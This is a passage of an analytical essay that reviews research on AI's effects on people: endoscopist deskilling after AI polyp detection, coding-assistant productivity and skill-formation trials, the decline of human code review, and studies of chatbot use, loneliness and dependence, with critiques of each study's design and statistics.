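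The *BMJ* panel, which included three patients, used the same trials and simulation and advised against routine use. It took the point of view of an individual patient, for whom the benefit is small and doubtful while more frequent colonoscopies are fairly likely. It called its recommendation weak because patients differ in how much they would put up with for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy issued a weak recommendation in favour, although Puig and Pellisé report that it also considered the effect on cancer and deaths limited and uncertain.

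The panels disagreed mainly about what to do when a benefit is uncertain and a burden is likely. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who did not work on its guideline, told GI & Hepatology News that in such cases "underlying values are critical" and that other bodies could reasonably decide either way.

These decisions are evidence against a simple version of the suspected bias. All three panels considered a large, well-measured gain in detection, but none treated it as proof of benefit, and two declined to recommend the software. However, companies had put the software on the market before the guidelines were published, and the *BMJ* panel noted that doctors were already using it increasingly.

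Some hospitals have rejected AI because it did not improve even the proxy, adenoma detection. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a three-month test at Stanford in which endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without. The unit stopped using the AI. Other studies of ordinary practice have found smaller gains than the randomised trials, or none, although one large trial in routine care found a gain.

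### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Neither the AGA nor the *BMJ* panel listed a loss of skill among the harms it weighed. The European society had warned of the risk in 2019, but Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found no original research on it when they searched the medical literature up to November 2024 for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. By then, researchers had run more than 40 randomised trials of detection. This imbalance in research fits the suspected bias towards measured benefits much better than the guidelines do.

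Budzyń and colleagues drew on a larger trial called ACCEPT. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, and from then on the equipment switched it on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while people got used to the system.

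The comparison covered 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 endoscopists, who averaged almost 28 years' experience. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, and the endoscopists found six cancers before the change and eight after. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to detect a moderate decline in either.

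A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same months. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for both, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier endoscopists may also have withdrawn the camera faster, but the study had no data on withdrawal time.

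The first period ran from September into late November or December and the second lasted until March, so a seasonal pattern or an existing downward trend would have looked like an effect of AI. A comparison with a few centres that had not adopted AI would have helped, since a similar fall there would have pointed to another cause. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain the larger falls at those two centres, but not why detection fell at all four.

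The results with AI switched on also raise doubts about the loss of skill. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when the same endoscopists worked without it before its introduction, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, and AI had made up for it, the rate with AI should have been at least 28.4%. Either AI made up for only half of the loss, or something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI.

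Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that earlier trials may have missed a fall in detection. During the second period, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, a gain of 2.9 points, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the first period. A randomised trial that started after AI arrived would have recorded the gain and missed the loss. This is a form of interference, in which using AI on some patients changes how the same doctor examines patients in the comparison group. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had already worked with AI.

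Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost an ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on. In a letter responding to the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the ability to work without AI, and propose regular practice with it switched off. In reply to this and other letters, three members of the Polish team described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

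### No clear change in Norway

The largest prospective test so far is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists across 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

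The inexperienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Those with the lowest rates did very few examinations in the third phase, which raised the group's average. After allowing for differences between individuals, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and third phases. The experienced group had rates of 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant changes. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

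The trial is reassuring but does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding something after AI with the odds before it, is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) in the Norwegian estimate and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish one, and the two intervals overlap. Evidence on the inexperienced group is weaker, because three of its seven members did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the third phase. The group was also still learning. Its first-phase and third-phase examinations were almost a year and a half apart on average, and the experience gained in between could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

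The two studies also measured different things. Norwegian endoscopists counted polyps of at least 5 mm, judged by eye, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, confirmed by laboratory tests. A doctor who began to overlook tiny adenomas would therefore score lower on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. Such a change would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas found in Poland and would make the loss of skill less serious for patients.

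The timing differed too, with AI and non-AI days alternating in Poland, while the Norwegian endoscopists did their third phase after AI use had ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI is no longer in use. If so, it could still persist in a hospital where AI is on in some rooms and off in others, which is closer to the Polish situation.

Two other studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists in Japan for three years after AI was introduced. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI held steady, and those who already found the most adenomas kept improving. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But ordinary practice over three years could also have improved the endoscopists' skills.

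The other study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six beginner endoscopists in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations each, those trained with AI had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, perhaps a habit they had formed in response to the constant alerts. The difference in detection is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because the study compared only three doctors with three others. In Norway, individual rates ranged from 12% to 46% before anyone used AI, so a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily arise by chance.

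So far, one study has found a loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, two have found no clear change, and one small study has found an advantage for trainees. In July 2026, a month after the Norwegian trial appeared, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported that evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and computer science. The colonoscopy studies do not support a claim that strong. The article also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

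### How often AI would have to be on

If AI improves detection when it is on and worsens it when it is off, the overall effect depends on how often endoscopists use it. Let g be the gain in percentage points when AI is on, l the loss when it is off, and q the share of examinations with AI. The overall change in the detection rate is

q·g − (1 − q)·l

This is positive when q is greater than l/(g + l). With the 8-point gain from the trials and the 6-point loss from Poland, the threshold is 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital that used AI in fewer than 43% of its examinations would find adenomas in fewer patients than before it bought the software.

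In a study cited by Orzeszko and colleagues, endoscopists who could choose whether to use AI turned it on in 52.1% of examinations, and detection did not improve. With these inputs, that level of use would raise the overall detection rate by only 1.3 percentage points. By Lehr's formula, detecting such a change would take almost 20,000 examinations in each group. The study's result is therefore consistent with a gain that small, but also with the AI system not helping at all.

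The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Change with AI on (points) | Change with AI off (points) | Share of examinations that must use AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trial gain and Polish loss | +8 | −6 | 43% |
| Smallest loss in the Polish 95% interval | +8 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Largest loss in the Polish 95% interval | +8 | −10.5 | 57% |
| Comparison groups in the trials had already lost 6 points | +2 | −6 | 75% |
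| Polish rates with and without AI | −3.1 | −6 | No share is enough |
| Norwegian beginners, assuming no loss | +7.6 | 0 | Any share |

The 8-point gain is doubtful because studies of everyday practice often find less. It may also be measured from the wrong baseline. The formula requires the gain over what endoscopists achieved before they had AI, but trials measure the gain over unassisted examinations done at the same time. If endoscopists in the comparison groups had already lost 6 points, the gain over their earlier performance would be only 2. The 6-point loss is doubtful for the reasons that make the Polish study hard to interpret, and the Norwegian results are compatible with no loss. Those results also count polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

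The calculation also gives every percentage point of the detection rate equal value. If AI mostly helps endoscopists find tiny adenomas, and they mostly miss tiny ones without it, neither the gain nor the loss may affect many cancers. Hospitals could then worry less about lost skill, but they would also have less reason to buy AI.

Puig and Pellisé expect large studies such as ACCEPT to show whether better detection prevents cancers. ACCEPT is less suited to measuring a loss of skill, because endoscopists at its centres work with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Researchers could also randomly assign whole centres to receive AI now or a year later, then compare how well their endoscopists detect polyps with it switched off. The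 centres still waiting for AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons.

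## Coding assistants: output now, skill later

A hospital can switch off its polyp-detection software for a day and see how well its doctors do without it. This would be harder with coding assistants, because many programmers no longer want to work without them. Researchers therefore struggle to measure even the benefit of these tools, and measuring a loss of skill that builds up over years is harder still.

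### Too few people willing to work without AI

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers described 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster. The tools have since changed too much for the 19% figure to apply today, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of the time AI saves them.

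METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

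METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because the trial probably missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some did not complete all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of them.

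A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds two of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers eight tasks and finds a saving of 19%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, though it believes only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by itself) was running, which made their hours hard to count. People still shared the 18% as a finding, according to an April blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

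Any trial of this kind needs people willing to go without the product, and they become rarer and less typical as it spreads. Those who agree may use it anyway. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 35% of the group told to work without AI used it, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, it is unlikely that anyone will ever repeat METR's original measurements.

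Some researchers now compare one AI model with another instead. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A US export control directive created a natural experiment by cutting off all customers' access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared developers who lost the model with developers who had never used it. The best model still available to those who lost it had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark. The conclusion in the paper's title is in some tension with METR's result, but METR timed a single task in a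 pilot, while this study examined how often projects accepted developers' changes in ordinary work.

Once there is no group without AI left to study, researchers can still compare users of different models. These comparisons can show what a better model adds, but not a harm that all the models cause, such as a loss of skill, because both groups would suffer it equally. A staggered release could have kept a group without AI for longer.

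### How much more programmers produce

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

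AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is a gain of 46%. A simpler estimate, which treats adoption as a single jump, gives 42%. When they compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, the estimate fell to between 14% and 18% and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that this method understates an effect that grows with use. It also had few developers left for comparison by the end, because 451 of the 564 in the analysis adopted AI at some point.

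The median pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals miss most defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

Code review changed much more. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's target measured how many changes were accepted, but not how carefully anyone had read them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will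 neglect the unmeasured task under such a target, although the volume of new code would have strained the reviewers even without one.

AI coding tools increase the amount of code written more than the amount of software released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They estimate that adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and software releases by 30%. They found no increase in the total use of new apps on four large app marketplaces during the apps' first three months. The researchers compared AI users with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using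 it privately.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A version of their model with one stage and equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, is

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

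Y is finished output, X is the amount of code, and H is human effort on the later steps. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If the amount of code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

Both studies' data end by May 2026, and the models have improved since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reports new measurements of how long a task models can complete, based on the time a human would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length had been doubling every four months, and progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design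 new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

### What people learn when AI does the task

Shen and Tamkin measured skill directly. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

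The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

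Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
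| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But they chose to ask, so they may already have been keener to learn. Only two to seven people used each of the six approaches, which is too few to rank them.

Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic supported a test for harm from the kind of product it sells and published an unfavourable result, which counts against the idea that developers never look for such harms. But coding assistants were already widely used when it did so.

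Larger experiments have used schoolwork instead of programming. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems. In their first experiment, one group worked on twelve problems with GPT-5, which already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

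Part of that gap came from a design flaw, as Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. Together, this rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, first screened everyone with an unaided test. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

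In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. Those who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their skills, so the people who did so were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with. Similar self-selection may explain some of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

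In a larger school experiment published in *PNAS*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4 and then take an exam unaided. Students who used an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam than those who never had GPT-4. A tutoring version that gave hints reduced the harm. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had done coursework with AI also performed worse later, and that the difference lasted.

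*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, is much weaker evidence. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. With 18 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.94 SD or more, by Lehr's formula. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used neither tool wrote with ChatGPT. The study can show that brain activity differed while people wrote with and without ChatGPT. It cannot show that any difference lasts or that ChatGPT damages the brain, since less activity during an easier task is not an injury.

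### From a quiz to a career

The experiments with programmers and with fractions tested people within minutes and mostly measured failure to learn. None tested whether experienced programmers lose skills. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where studies of endoscopists have had conflicting results.

A low quiz score now means a worse programmer in ten years only if the gap in knowledge lasts, similar gaps add up over many tasks, and the programmer doesn't use the time AI saves to learn something equally valuable. The gap may not last, since someone who needs the library again next month might learn it then in an afternoon.

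A rough model shows how much depends on facts that nobody has measured. Suppose that a programmer forgets a fraction f of a skill each month, and that regular practice has so far exactly made up for it. If AI reduces useful practice to a share p of what it was, the loss after t months, as a share of the original skill, is

(1 − p)·(1 − e^(−f·t))

With practice halved and 5% of skill forgotten each month, the loss is about 2% after one month and 23% after a year, and it eventually approaches 50%. With 1% forgotten each month, the loss after a year is 6%. If checking AI-written code is as good practice as writing it, p is 1 and there is no loss. The experiments suggest that p is below 1 for people who ask only for answers, because they get less useful practice, but sessions of an hour or less are too short to estimate f.

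It is also unclear whether any error makes the measured loss too large or too small. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer agents, because people no longer have to think about what to ask. But their participants were paid a flat fee and had to finish as quickly as possible, so they had little reason to stop and learn. An engineer who must maintain the code for years may take more care to understand it.

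### Does the skill still matter?

Perhaps programmers can lose some skills without harm. Few of them today could write the machine instructions that their code turns into, and hardly anyone minds, because compilers do the translation reliably. If AI becomes as reliable at writing and debugging code, a quiz taken without AI will test skills that programmers no longer need. This argument is serious because the length of task that models can complete is growing rapidly.

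People usually argue that coding skills still matter because someone has to supervise the AI. Shen and Tamkin included debugging and code reading in their quiz because people need these skills to catch a model's mistakes, and debugging is where the group that used AI did worst. A programmer who has never learned how a library fails may approve faulty code that uses it.

This answer assumes that people supervise, and often they don't. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did take place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. The share of pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage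 points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, however, the share fell from about 50% before coding agents were in use to below 30%.

If nobody reads the code, keeping programmers able to read it protects nobody. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reversals had not grown as a share of pull requests by April 2026, even though much of the review had moved to AI. The case for keeping the skill is strongest where a mistake would be serious and automated tests would miss it, and weakest for code that a machine can check completely. Programmers may also come to need judgment about what to build more than debugging skill, and none of the quizzes tested that judgment.

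### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to follow programmers for about two years. Banning AI for that long would probably fail for the same reasons as METR's trial, but researchers could vary how much programmers practise without it. Half of the teams at several companies, chosen at random, would work without AI one day a week, while the other teams used it as they liked. Assigning whole teams would limit how much the two groups affect each other, since colleagues share code and advice. If AI raises output by 46%, as in He and colleagues' main estimate, the unaided day would reduce those teams' weekly output by about 6%.

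Everyone would take two tests at the start, after one year and again after two years. In the first test, they would read and debug unfamiliar code without AI, using material they had not worked on for at least a month. Someone would have to monitor their screens, as Shen and Tamkin did after their early pilots. In the second, they would look for faults researchers had planted in AI-written code, using any AI tools they wanted. Comparing the results would directly test whether unaided skill still helps people supervise AI.

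A study needs 400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 SD, according to Lehr's formula. Teammates tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. With teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the study needs 540 people per group, or 720 if a quarter of the participants drop out.

If the teams with an unaided day did better on the first test but not on the second, the lost skill would matter little as long as AI remained available. If they did better on both, companies would have a reason to pay for the practice. If they did no better on either, the result would be harder to interpret, because one day a week may be too little to preserve a skill. The study should therefore also include beginners. Training courses could randomly assign some classes to spend their first six months without AI, before the students come to depend on it, and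 give all the classes the same two tests two years later.

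## Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Researchers can test a programmer's skill with a debugging exercise, but to measure loneliness they have to ask people how they feel. A chatbot developer's usage records show how often people open the chatbot, how long they stay and whether they come back, but not how lonely they feel.

Three people might each use a chatbot for two hours a day. One is studying for an exam with its help, another keeps meaning to cut down but doesn't, and the third lost her husband last year and has nobody else to talk to in the evenings. The chatbot is valuable to the first and may be harming the second, while the third was lonely before she started using it. Their usage records look the same. A fall in use is just as ambiguous, because people may leave a chatbot when it disappoints them or when they make friends.

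Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support during the previous year, and 4% did so every day.

### Surveys and a year-long cohort

A cross-sectional survey, such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, questions each person once and is good at showing how common a behaviour is and who does it. In their survey, younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used it for company. Most people who used AI this way chose general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used AI designed for companionship.

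A survey of this kind cannot show whether AI affects loneliness, whether lonely people seek AI out, or whether some other factor explains the link. The same problem affects a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), users who had few friends and made virtual ones reported poor well-being.

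A cohort study can at least show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted later loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt afterwards.

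In the 404 Media news article *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk says loneliness also predicted later chatbot use on the single question, and both effects were small. He warns against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

### Trials that compared one chatbot with another

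Random assignment can rule out such explanations, but only for the factors that researchers assign. They can measure the effect of a chatbot's voice by randomly giving some people a chatbot that speaks and others one that writes. But participants choose how long they use it, so the same method can't show the effect of using it for an hour a day.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished.

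In the updated report, neither the form of the chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence (relying on the chatbot for emotional support) or problematic use (using it compulsively or unhealthily). The trial had about 327 people for each form of chatbot. By Lehr's formula, that is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

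The trial also had no control group without a chatbot. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising less, but the time of year or the weekly questionnaires could have caused either change. In the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) say they would add such a control group if they ran the trial again.

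Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so this finding does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, though news reports often present it that way. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start only partly solves the problem. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to the chatbot much more and be lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for their answers on the first day would not account for the break-up.

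Phang and colleagues show how complicated these associations are. People who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1). Those who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22), although use accounted for under 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. Yet people who started with little social contact tended to gain some over the month. The researchers suspect regression to the mean, because some people had probably joined during an unusually solitary week.

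In an early analysis of the trial that adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, voice users fared better than text users. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the version people received partly determined how long they used it. Among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Someone who talks to a plain text version for an hour a day may be needier than someone who talks to an engaging voice for just as long, so comparing the two is no longer a fair test of the effect of voice.

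The companion paper also analysed more than 3 million ordinary conversations from when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. Software searched them for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most conversations contained few such cues, and a small minority of people accounted for a large share of the cues. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had led to this behaviour.

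If any harm is similarly concentrated, it may barely change the average. If 2% of users became lonelier by one standard deviation (SD) and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 SD, and a trial would need 40,000 people per group to detect it. A trial of only the heaviest users would need far fewer.

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth more precisely. They added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of an open model called Llama 3.1 70B. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, by changing the vector's strength. The friendlier ones joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants one version and one topic, either personal matters or British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot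 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A company that had compared them for only a day would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Warmth also improved people's mood by about 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month too.

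People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Those given warm versions scored 6 points higher both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

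"Dependence" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. Their measure of wanting the chatbot was sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. On average, the warm versions did not measurably worsen people's health. Emotional health did not differ between the warm and cold groups (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health, which included loneliness, differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average differences over a month.

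The topic of conversation made slightly more difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed politics, but about the same as a group in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison suggests but does not establish that personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm.

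### Trials that compared a chatbot with something else

To find out whether people are better off with a chatbot, researchers need a comparison group that does something else. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) used such comparisons and found a benefit. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a university publication, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, and the effect was about as large as that of talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. In another study, people who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

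Someone who feels lonely at midnight may have no one to talk to, so fifteen minutes of relief from a chatbot is a real benefit. But feeling less lonely just after a conversation doesn't necessarily mean being less lonely in general.

Psychologists at the University of British Columbia tested whether the relief from talking to a chatbot accumulates over time. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Ruo-Ning Li, 2025) describes their trial of 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

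Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in a diary, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students showed more care in return when texting a person. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

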